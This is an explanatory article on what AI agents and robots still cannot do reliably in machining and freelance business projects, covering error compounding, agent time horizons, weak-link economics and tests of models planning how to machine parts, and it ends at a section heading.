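# What AI still cannot do reliably in manufacturing and complex business work, and how fast that is changing

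## What the work demands and what would count as automating it

Automation is the use of technology to perform tasks with little or no human involvement. Factories have used robots for repetitive physical work since 1961. In the 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) based on large language models began to do tasks that nobody had spelled out step by step. It has advanced furthest in programming and mathematics. It remains much less reliable at planning and making physical parts, controlling robots, completing whole projects for clients and running a business over months. The size of that gap depends on what the work consists of and which of several meanings of "automated" is used.

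### Models, scaffolds and agents

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. Many current models also accept images. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, the model by itself has no memory between calls and stops after answering one prompt. It can write a request to search the web or run a program, but other software has to carry out the request.

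That other software is the scaffold. It gives the model instructions, tools and a memory, calls it again after every step and decides when to stop. (Hugging Face reserves the word "harness" for the part that runs the loop, but says usage has not settled. The wide sense of "scaffold", everything around the model, is enough for reading test results.) A model inside a scaffold is an AI agent, which the software developer Simon Willison defines as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight.

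Any test of an agent therefore tests both the language model and the software it works with. In *MillBill* (2026), an agent that plans how to cut metal parts, the language model chooses the operations, the cutters and how hard to cut. Conventional geometry software computes every coordinate, simulates the cut and sends the errors back to the model, so both contribute to a good result.

### A brass part, from drawing to delivery

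*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a part that most machinists in a small shop would consider routine. Karvonen is an AI researcher who has also machined prototype parts for rocket engines. The part is a brass rod 3/16 of an inch across (just under 5 mm) and more than ten times as long as it is wide. It has fine threads, two flats on opposite sides near one end, threaded holes, and a cross-hole near the other end, close to a thicker shoulder. Making it takes a lathe, which spins the metal against a tool, and a mill, which spins the tool against clamped metal. Both are CNC (computer numerical control) machines, which follow a program.

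The shop first has to decide whether to take the order, at what price and by when. The president of MSP Manufacturing, an Indiana firm that makes aircraft parts, told Kahn (*Can AI help America make stuff again?*, 2025) that the firm used to turn away any order due in under three weeks, partly because its three or so programmers were a bottleneck.

Then someone reads the drawing, where small details matter. For instance, the radius in the corner of the flats determines which cutter can make them.

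The next step is the machining plan, the ordered list of cuts, tools, clamping set-ups and measurements. Standard practice, as *MillBill* encodes it, is to cut the reference surfaces first, then rough out all the features, finish them, make the holes and remove the burrs last. This sequence is not enough for the brass rod, which is so slender that it bends away from the tool or vibrates against it (chatter). The textbook remedy is to support the far end, but the pressure can bow soft brass. Karvonen's solution is to start with a bar 3/4 of an inch thick, four times the final diameter, and cut it to size in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal holds the rod stiff. This goes against the usual advice to take light passes, and it is impossible if a buyer has already ordered thin bar to save brass. The plan also has to cover workholding, the way the part is clamped. If the clamp grips the end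 where the cross-hole goes, it blocks the drill, even if the clamp and the part are rotated together.

Turning the plan into a program takes between an hour and a half and a full day per part at MSP. Theo Saville, whose company CloudNC sells software for this task, told Kahn that working out how to make one part involves about 30 subproblems, including heat, vibration, chip build-up and the limits of the machine. Engineers have tried for decades to automate the whole chain from design to program, but according to *MillBill*, shops still relied on human experts for it as of November 2026.

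After that the work becomes physical. A machinist mounts the tools, clamps the bar and sets the zero point from which the machine measures, using an already machined surface because the raw end of a bar is too rough to be a reliable reference. The machine then cuts by itself while the machinist watches. Letting the part drop freely may damage its threads, so a machinist might leave it attached by a small nub and break it off by hand. The part is then inspected. The trade sometimes demands accuracy of 0.0001 inch, or about 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*, revised in August 2025. The last steps are packing, shipping and invoicing.

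### An apartment design, from brief to acceptance

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 finished business projects, most of them bought from freelancers, to test AI agents. Half of the projects with recorded times took the professional 11.5 hours or more, and the median price was $200.

In one of them, a client wants three designs for an existing bathroom and six furniture layouts for the apartment around it. The client supplies an official floor plan in metric units, photographs and some extra measurements. The designer has to work out how these fit together, build a 3D model, and render at least three views of each bathroom design, with a sheet of materials and finishes. The furniture plans must give dimensions in feet and inches. The designer then picks a final layout and draws plans for its lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation.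 All of these files must agree, so a designer who moves a wall in one file has to update the others.

The work is finished when the client accepts it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried to measure acceptance with a checklist for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. They settled on asking evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work, at least as good as what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

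In a real commission, the designer also finds the client, quotes a price, asks what an unclear sentence in the brief meant, revises the work and chases payment. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, requires a team, has no fixed end or takes months to judge. They also instructed the agents not to ask questions.

| | Brass part | Apartment design |
|---|---|---|
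| Digital steps | Reading the drawing file, writing and simulating the program, scheduling, ordering metal, invoicing | Modelling, rendering, drafting, converting units, exporting files |
| Physical steps | Mounting tools, clamping, cutting, handling, measuring, packing | None within the brief. Someone measured and photographed the rooms beforehand, and a contractor checks the dimensions on site afterwards |
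| Matters of judgment | Whether to take the order, how to hold a rod that bends, whether an odd measurement means a bad part or a bad reading | Which layout to call final, whether the finishes suit the room, whether the work is good enough to send |

### Once, every time, for less money, and the whole job

A single success shows that a task is possible, but customers pay for reliability, which Bengio and colleagues define as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions the system was designed for. Reliability is harder to achieve on long jobs because small chances of error at each step compound. The consequences of an error also vary widely. A bad rendering wastes an afternoon, whereas Karvonen reports causing thousands of dollars of damage in his early years as a machinist, and some of MSP's parts are guards that keep pilots from launching missiles by accident.

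Cost is a separate hurdle, and a cheap attempt does not guarantee a cheap result. Suppose an AI attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k*, the chance that it is acceptable is *p*, and a professional charges *H*. A buyer who tries the AI first and hires the professional if it fails pays on average

*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*H*,

which is less than *H* only when *c* + *k* is less than *pH*. In the 2025 tests of Mazeika and colleagues an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and an evaluator needed about 11 minutes to judge it. For a $200 project with a one-in-ten chance of success, *pH* is $20, so checking may cost up to about $17. At one chance in a hundred, *pH* is $2 and the attempt alone costs more than that. Mazeika and colleagues have their own measure of savings, "autoflation", the fall in the total price of all the projects when each goes to the cheapest method that succeeds. It counts neither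 the failed attempts nor the checking, so it is better read as a ceiling on what a buyer would save.

Partial automation can save time long before these problems are solved. MSP's president said that CloudNC's software cut the time to program a part from 90 minutes to seven, plus 15 minutes for an operator to refine the result. The figures come from a satisfied customer, but a saving of that kind is plausible because the person who refines the program also checks it. MSP lets operators use the software only after they have produced a part on their own.

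Perfect programming software would remove most of a CNC programmer's work, but it would not automate the machinist's job, which would stay largely the same. Writing the programs is often the programmer's job, not the machinist's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists reading drawings, setting up machines, aligning and securing tools and workpieces, monitoring, cutting and verifying among a machinist's duties, and some machinists also repair broken parts.

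### Why robots that repeat came before robots that adapt

The first industrial robot, Unimate, went to work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's own body, uses the international standard's definition of an industrial robot, which its *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* (2026) gives as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". In September 2026, IFR (2026) reported that a record 5 million were in operation in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year.

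Most of these machines succeed because people have done the adapting for them. Engineers build a fixture that presents every part in the same place at the same angle, fence off the area and program one sequence of motions. The robot then hardly needs to perceive anything. Manufacturing engineers call this "programmable automation" because a new program changes the motions. In "fixed automation", the sequence is built into the hardware. Both kinds only repeat what people have arranged. A CNC mill is programmable automation, which is why cutting was the least troublesome step in the story of the brass rod.

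The economics depend on the length of the run. Ninety minutes of programming adds about half a second per part when spread over 10,000 identical parts, but a single part bears the full ninety minutes, plus the fixture. "Reprogrammable" in the definition means that somebody can repeat this setup for the next product.

In adaptive automation, the machine itself must sense how each part or room differs from the last and adjust its movements to suit. One approach is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In April 2026 the City University of New York's business-reporting site quoted a representative of the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls as saying that existing technologies are good at "doing one task 10,000 times". He hoped AI-guided welding would work where he needs "10,000 things done just once". Shipbuilding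 involves many such one-off tasks, as does work in repair shops, building sites and kitchens.

Manufacturers in the same article mostly preferred robots built for one purpose to general-purpose humanoids. This makes economic sense for a firm with a long run of one product, which gains little from a robot that can also do other things, while the added flexibility raises the price and creates new ways to fail. Small firms with short runs would gain the most from that flexibility but can least afford it. Even in Western Europe, which IFR ranks ahead of North America and Asia, manufacturers had 267 robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, or about one for every 37 employees.

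### Three meanings of general automation

Forecasters and company leaders talk about the point at which automation becomes general, and they do not all mean the same event.

Some people mean automating remote work, so that AI can do nearly everything a person could do through a computer. That would include programming the brass rod job but not clamping the rod. This standard is close to "artificial general intelligence", which Bengio and colleagues define as matching or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not quite show that AI had met it, as the index's makers point out, because they left out some remote work, including tutoring and project management.

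Others mean all work, including physical work. To make the brass rod, a machine would have to load the bar, notice the chatter, rescue the threads and measure the result, in thousands of shops with different equipment. Karvonen expects skilled physical jobs to be automated well after office work, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that nearly all jobs will be automated at about the same time.

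The remaining meaning of automation is that machines actually do most of the work people used to be paid for. That requires more than a capable machine. Owners have to find the money, customers and regulators have to accept the result, and the machine has to cost less than the wages it replaces. Fortress Marine Anchors, a Florida firm with four machinists, told the CUNY reporter that it saw no robots on its shop floor for now because it did not want to waste time or money. A firm like that could keep working the same way for years after a suitable robot went on sale.

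### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theoretical arguments can explain why one task should be harder for a machine than another, but they are a poor guide to how long it will stay harder, because a new method may remove the obstacle they are based on.

Controlled tests give each model the same task under the same rules, so they are the best way to compare models and track change over time, but they leave out parts of the real work. *MillBill* scores a machining program by the share of the part's surface that ends up within a set distance of the design after a simulated cut. In its main results that distance is 0.1 mm, about forty times coarser than the finest accuracy machinists work to. The simulation calculates only which metal the moving cutter sweeps away, so a rod that would bend under a real tool still comes out straight. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation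 gap" for the general problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness in the real world.

Evidence from working factories and shops includes the missing practical difficulties, but companies choose which installations to publicise, and few publish their failures. Official statistics cover the whole economy and are the only direct evidence about work handed over, but they arrive late and often count the wrong thing for this purpose. IFR's figure of 5 million robots, for example, doesn't show how many can handle a part that arrives crooked.

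A measured trend shows how fast AI is improving on what the test measures. Extending the trend assumes that the improvement will continue and that the test will keep resembling the work. Forecasts rely on all of the above plus the forecaster's judgment, so they are useful mainly because they can be specific enough to check later. Even specialists consider a wide range of outcomes plausible. For 2030, Bengio and colleagues include everything from a plateau near early-2026 capabilities to a dramatic acceleration.

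## Why long and physical tasks are hard: the theoretical arguments

### How errors compound

Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p* (its per-step reliability), the steps are independent, and a single uncorrected mistake makes the job fail. The chance of finishing the job is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job in 37% of attempts, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it in about 90%. To complete 99% of such jobs, an agent can make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

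Most real jobs are more forgiving than this, because whoever is doing them notices some of the mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, its chance of success rises to

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ.

An agent that is 99% reliable per step and recovers from 90% of its errors (*r* = 90%) does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable per step and cannot recover. How high *r* can go depends on the work. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but a machinist who cuts a thread too deep cannot replace the metal. An agent that checks its own work may also miss an error because it repeats the misreading that caused it.

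On a production line, a failed cycle wastes one part or a few minutes but doesn't affect the other cycles, so *p*ⁿ exaggerates the damage. The main problem is that someone has to stay nearby to deal with stoppages. A robot with a one-minute cycle completes 480 cycles in an eight-hour shift. At 99% reliability it stops about five times per shift, and fewer than one shift in a hundred passes without a stoppage. At 99.9% it stops about once every two shifts. If each intervention takes ten minutes, one attendant can look after at most ten such robots at 99% reliability and a hundred at 99.9%, and fewer in practice because stoppages sometimes coincide.

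The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent. Errors often cluster, for instance when an agent misunderstands a brief and then gets everything after that wrong. If all the errors fall in the same few jobs, an agent with 99% average reliability per step could in principle complete 99% of its jobs without error. Average per-step reliability is therefore not enough to predict how an agent will do on long tasks.

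### A half-life for AI agents

Few jobs come with a countable list of steps, so Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, measured task length by time instead in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord used results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and had recorded how long each one took a skilled person. Ord noticed that success rates fell with task length roughly as they would if an agent had the same risk of failing in each minute that a skilled person would need for the task. Radioactive atoms also have a constant risk of decaying, so if this pattern holds, METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, would be the agent's half-life.

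Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. If *T* is the horizon at 50% success, the horizon at any other success rate *s* is

*T* × ln(*s*) / ln(0.5).

For an agent with a 24-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, this gives horizons of about 7.7 hours at 80%, 21 minutes at 99% and two minutes at 99.9%. The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured by early 2025, Ord put the delay at about four years. Faster progress would shorten the delay in proportion.

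Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks are hard because they contain many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are bad at recovering. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant risk of failure would then imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. This could mean that people correct their early mistakes, but Ord pointed out that it could also be an artefact of averaging over people of different ability.

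### Where the constant rate breaks down

Hamilton (2026) challenged the constant rate by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis with an extra parameter *k* that lets the risk of failure change over time. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton got values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

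A falling risk sounds like good news, and for tasks longer than the 50% horizon it is. For short tasks that must nearly always succeed, it makes the estimate worse. The formula becomes *T* × (ln(*s*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*), with these results for the same 24-hour agent:

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, falling risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 hours | 24 hours |
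| 80% | 7.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 hours | 1 hour |
| 99% | 21 minutes | 75 seconds |

Neither figure in the bottom row is very trustworthy. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, or slightly better, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Hamilton estimated that telling the two curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, but METR's collection has only a couple of hundred. So nobody knows how long a job these agents can do with 99% reliability, which is what buyers would most like to know.

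It is also unclear whether the risk of failure falls during any single task. If half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, the agent succeeds on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, even though the risk is constant within each task. A single constant rate that matched the four-hour result would predict only 20% at eight hours. The agent does better than that because nearly all its successes at eight hours are on easy tasks. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length can never rule out that the risk rises within each task.

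Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls, and signs that it rises for several of the stronger models. This reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task, but Zhao found that this assumption can fail in a test using chains of simple arithmetic, where each result feeds the next step. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost even more when Zhao lengthened its chains from 48 to 96 steps.

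So *p* can fall as *n* grows, in which case *p*ⁿ is too high if *p* was measured on short tests. The experiment tested only two small models on one arithmetic puzzle, so it is weak evidence about leading agents doing office work. It still suggests a remedy. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. A firm can likewise split a long job into parts and check the result at each handover, as long as somebody can tell whether that result is correct.

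For some kinds of work, the length of a task hardly affects whether AI succeeds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes from its main analysis benchmarks on which doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, because a time horizon means little there. A half-life means little there too. This may be true of freelance projects, since AI success on them does not fall with project length. An agent may fail a two-hour project that depends on one skill it lacks, yet complete a forty-hour project made up mostly of things it does well. Ord noted that AI models fail at some simple spatial problems that people solve in moments, while rote mathematics that would take a person ages is quick for a machine.

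### Why physical skill is hard to train

Missing skills need a different explanation from compounding errors. Karvonen argues that AI models lack machining skills because physical work provides little training data and few rewards that a computer can check, and is expensive to practise. By contrast, developers made models good at programming with huge amounts of existing code and with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning works best with a verifiable reward, a score that a computer can check by itself, such as whether a program passes its tests.

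Data is scarce because skilled work depends on tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down. Machinists don't record every consideration behind every set-up because it would take too long, and an apprentice learns faster beside a mentor. Programmers and lawyers don't write down all their reasoning either, but their work leaves behind code, revision histories and contracts that a model can read. A finished brass rod doesn't show that the machinist cut it in a single deep pass to keep it from bending.

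Physical work is hard to reward in training because many faults take years to show. Karvonen's examples are a part that fails slightly too often and wood that rots long after it was badly waterproofed. A training system can learn very little from a score that arrives five years later, mixed with the effects of weather and use. Business decisions have the same problem. Software can check within seconds whether an invoice adds up, but it may take a year to find out whether a discount was wise, and even then nobody sees what would have happened without it.

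Practice is expensive too. Karvonen estimates that his slow work as a learner cost his employers tens of thousands of dollars in revenue, and says that one mistake with heavy machinery can easily cost hundreds of thousands. Suppose a model needed a million attempts at a part that takes ten minutes to cut. One machine running day and night would take 19 years, and a hundred machines would take about ten weeks. The training would also require a million pieces of metal and people to clear up the crashes. Companies have paid larger bills, so cost alone does not make such training impossible.

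Simulation is the obvious way to reduce the cost. Karvonen accepts that the software machinists use to prepare programs can accurately simulate most cutting operations. That makes part of the reward checkable after all. A simulator needs only geometry to detect that a clamp blocks the drill or that a tool holder will hit a shoulder on the part, and a model can make those mistakes a million times in simulation without breaking anything. Predicting whether a slender rod will vibrate also requires measurements from real cuts, because vibration depends on the metal, the sharpness of the tool and the stiffness of the machine. Many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator. Simulators can also generate synthetic data (artificial training examples), but the data will omit the same effects the simulator does.

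Companies can also record the missing data. Cameras and sensors can follow skilled workers, and operators can steer robots by hand while a computer logs every movement, which is the purpose of robot-training centres. Recording weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, because a machine doesn't need an explanation if it can learn from enough demonstrations. Recording helps less with rare events, such as the crash that an experienced machinist avoids. More data also doesn't guarantee that everything will be automated quickly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data extends what machines can do. In the model, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly in the long run, even where automation eventually becomes complete.

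The most far-reaching reply is that AI may soon do AI research. Karvonen allows that an automated researcher might invent methods that learn from far fewer examples, or produce simulated data in bulk. Human apprentices show that learning from fewer examples is possible, since they become competent after thousands of parts, not millions. Faster research would not speed up slow feedback, such as badly sealed wood rotting, but it could reduce how much of that feedback a machine needs. The training argument explains well why programming came first, but it is weaker as a forecast because money and research can change everything it depends on.

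### Moravec's paradox

An older explanation is that physical skill is hard in itself. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match an adult at draughts or an intelligence test than a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so that people use them without noticing how much they involve. Abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort, so it feels harder than it is. If he is right, clamping a part by feel may involve more computation than planning the cuts.

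The economists Jones and Tonetti use a version of this idea in slides for a talk on *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). One of their key assumptions is that the tasks newly automated at any time are, on average, those at which labour is most expensive for what it produces. They link this to Moravec's paradox, with machines first taking over what people do badly. They make this assumption so that their calculations are possible, and do not present it as a finding.

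Critics object that the paradox rests on selected examples. Chess and walking are memorable because chess is easier for machines and walking is easier for people. Many other tasks are easy for both, such as sorting a short list, or hard for both, such as predicting a war. To test the claim, a researcher would have to list tasks without knowing how machines perform on them, then check whether the tasks that are easier for people tend to be harder for machines.

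The evolutionary explanation also does not easily account for the order in which AI gained its abilities. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet neural networks became very good at it years before they could do research mathematics. The availability of data explains this more simply, since the internet is full of labelled photographs but has almost no records of how hard a hand should grip. If data is the obstacle, robots should improve quickly once companies have recorded enough work. If the skills themselves are hard, robots trained on large collections of recordings should handle familiar objects well but still fail when a part arrives wet or slightly bent.

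### The weakest step limits the whole

Suppose that machines do master most of the steps in a job. The remaining steps can still decide what the whole is worth. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named this idea after the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's model, a product requires *n* tasks, and the quality *q* of each is the share of the product's full value that survives the way somebody performs it. The value of the output is proportional to

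*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

This is the compounding formula applied to value instead of success. Two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one, because adding workers does not make up for lower skill.

It follows that an unreliable machine does the most damage where everything else goes well. If a product requires ten tasks and nine are done at 99% quality, replacing a 99% worker on the tenth with a 90% machine removes about 8% of the product's full value. If the other nine are done at only 90%, the same replacement removes about 3.5%. A maker of aircraft parts therefore has more reason to reject an unreliable robot than a maker of cheap brackets does.

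The order of tasks also matters. Kremer showed that when firms can discard faulty items between stages, the most reliable workers belong at the end, because a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas, and he painted the face and hands. Machining the brass rod is similar, because a simulator can catch a bad program before any metal is cut, while a slip in the last operation ruins a nearly finished part. On this reasoning, automation should reach the planning before the final cuts.

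Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to AI and add that a worker has limited time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can concentrate on the rest and do them better. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. If a machine takes over *m* of *n* tasks, output rises whenever the machine's quality, as a fraction of the worker's earlier quality, is greater than

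((*n* − *m*) / *n*)^((*n* − *m*) / *m*).

With one task out of ten, the threshold is 39%, so a machine only 40% as good as the worker would still raise output. That is hard to believe of a machine shop. The result assumes that quality grows in proportion to the time spent. This may be roughly true of writing a proposal, but it is false of an operation that already succeeds 99% of the time, and spending more time on packing cannot fix a part with ruined threads.

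The model also implies that adoption happens in jumps rather than gradually. Imas points out that a firm gains little by automating one of a worker's twenty tasks if it must still employ someone for the other nineteen, but saves a whole salary when it automates the last one. He therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants.

Checking is another reason automation can advance in jumps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study chains of AI steps in which a person checks only the final output. Suppose that each of five steps takes a person ten minutes, that checking an AI result also takes ten minutes, and that the AI redoes the whole chain after every failure. Handing over a single step saves no time, because the check takes as long as the work. Handing over three steps in a row replaces 30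 minutes of work with ten minutes of checking per attempt. This saves time on average if all three steps succeed together more than one time in three, which requires a per-step reliability of about 69%. Below that level no chain saves time, so improvements in the AI change nothing for the firm. Just above it, the firm benefits from handing over three steps at once. At 80%, the firm does best with a single chain of all five steps, which takes about half an hour of checking on average instead of 50 minutes of work.

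A chain needs adjacent steps that AI can do. Demirer and colleagues found that in documented business processes, AI carries out a smaller share of the steps when those suited to it are scattered through the workflow. In an order for a brass part, reading the drawing, planning, programming and simulating come first and are a good candidate for a chain. Clamping and cutting then break it, and if the rod starts to vibrate, the work goes back to the planner. Workers' need to learn can also interrupt a chain. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, shows that workers may keep doing tasks a machine could take over because practice at one task makes them better at related ones. MSP Manufacturing's rule that operators must first produce a part without the programming software fits this pattern.

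The same logic applies to whole economies. In the full paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, total output depends on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. A number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and a value below 1 makes every task essential. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

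(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, making cognitive labour, roughly a third of the economy, infinitely productive would raise output by about 19%.

That last result is very sensitive to σ. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples. Measurements from past decades can guide the choice of σ, but they come from a time when no machine could do most cognitive work. The argument has some historical support. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet average US incomes kept growing by about 2% a year (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that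 growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

The main dispute is over how quickly that happens. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas in practice a bottleneck attracts money and talent because relieving it is so profitable. AI could also serve as a growing stock of digital workers, which would ease the shortage of slowly improving human labour. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner. Coey's objection is a good one for work that computers can do, but it is weaker where the bottleneck is a machine that takes years to build or a fault that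 takes years to appear.

Firms can also remove a weak step by changing the work. The formulas leave this out because they treat the list of tasks as fixed. Imas describes warehouses in other countries that were designed from the start for machines and have hardly any people inside, so no robot had to learn to find its way around a building made for humans. Firms can change the product too. If the customer accepts a thicker and shorter brass rod, it will not bend under an ordinary cut, and machinists no longer need the trick they learn from their mentors.

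## Tests of whether AI can plan how to make a part

If a customer won't accept a thicker rod, someone has to plan how to cut the thin one. Because a machining plan is only text, writing one should suit a language model better than any other task in a machine shop. Karvonen ranks it among the easiest parts of the job.

### One brass rod, April 2025

In April 2025 Karvonen showed the brass rod to leading AI models, gave them its dimensions and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a mill and a lathe. He tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He judged the plans himself by comparing them with his own, and found major mistakes in all of them.

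Most of the models failed before they began planning. They missed the flats or the holes, or described a nonexistent hole along the length of the rod. If a plan leaves out the flats, the shop makes a rod without them, even if the rest of the plan is sensible. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one in four attempts, but it always missed the small radius in the corner of the flats, which a machinist needs to know to choose the cutter. It also sometimes described two sets of threaded holes across the rod, which is too thin for the threads to grip.

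Even when Gemini described the part fairly accurately, it planned the cuts as if the rod were short and stiff. Machinists take special care when a part is more than about three times as long as it is wide, and this one is more than ten times as long. Under the same sideways force, a rod held at one end bends in proportion to the cube of its length, so it bends about 37 times as much at ten diameters long as at three. As the rod bends away from the tool, the tool removes too little metal and leaves the free end too thick. If the rod vibrates instead, the surface comes out rippled. When Karvonen asked about vibration, Gemini suggested supporting the far end, but that can bow soft brass. It never suggested his own solution, starting with a bar four times as thick. Stiffness grows with the fourth power of the diameter, so the uncut part of that bar is 256 times as stiff as the finished rod.

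Gemini usually chose a way of holding the part that made the cross-hole impossible to drill. Its plan was to clamp one end of the rod in a collet block, a square clamp that lets a machinist turn a round part by exactly 90 degrees, then mill the exposed features, turn the block and drill the cross-hole. But the block would still be gripping the end where the cross-hole goes, so the drill would hit the block.

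Several smaller errors would also have ruined the part. Gemini's plans sometimes made it optional to start the cross-hole with a spot drill, a short, stiff drill that makes a dimple. Without the dimple, a thin drill slides off a curved surface and may break. The spot drills in the plans were often so wide that they would have hit the nearby shoulder, a mistake Karvonen had made himself. Gemini also suggested clamping the rod by its fine brass threads, which would probably have damaged them.

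### Two lathe parts and a mark scheme

A year later, general-purpose models were doing better on simple parts. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the company Amodo, describes a scored test from 2026 that took a weekend to build. The test uses two parts made on a lathe, the second more complex than the first. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and a version of Gemini, received an engineering drawing and a choice of stock and tools. They had to return the plan in JSON, a fixed format that a program can read, with separate entries for details such as the tool and the start and end of each cut.

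Software then applied Andy's mark scheme, which has about 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks per part. Some checks cover the order of steps, such as whether rough cuts come before finishing cuts. Others cover numbers, such as whether a finished diameter is within tolerance (the permitted range of error). The score is the percentage of checks passed.

Andy found that a plan scoring 95% usually still contained at least one error that would scrap the part, and therefore treats most plans below 100% as failures. For example, after cutting the end of the bar flat, a machinist has to reset the lathe's position readout. If the plan omits this, every later length is wrong. If it omits the support for the bar's free end, the part bends and every later dimension is wrong. Other errors are harmless, such as choosing a clamp that takes longer to adjust. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each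 of 40 checks, it would pass all 40 in only 13% of runs. Perfect plans may be somewhat more common than that in practice, because a single error, such as forgetting the support, can fail several checks at once.

Models sometimes produced a workable plan for the simpler part. They usually put the operations in the right order, including withdrawing the support before cutting the finished part free, so that the part doesn't get trapped. They mostly aimed for the middle of the tolerance range. Andy offered a bar that was long enough for the part but left only 5 mm for clamping and cutting off, and every model rejected it every time. In a few runs, the models allowed for the thread swelling during cutting by starting from slightly less than the nominal 10 mm, but in most they missed this.

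No run produced a working plan for the harder part. In many runs, the model got lost in long reasoning and didn't produce a plan that the software could score. Opus 4.6 was especially prone to this. In other runs, models confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one, or left out the support or the reset, which the same models had included elsewhere. Most models also usually didn't extend a cut the extra 2 mm or so that leaves room to separate the part cleanly.

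The models' scores did not improve when Andy let them review their plans, first without guidance, then with a sentence on what to check, and then with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. A second look might have been expected to catch a forgotten step that the model had handled correctly before. An agent that gains this little from checking its own work has to get nearly every step right the first time.

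### What one evaluator and a few parts can show

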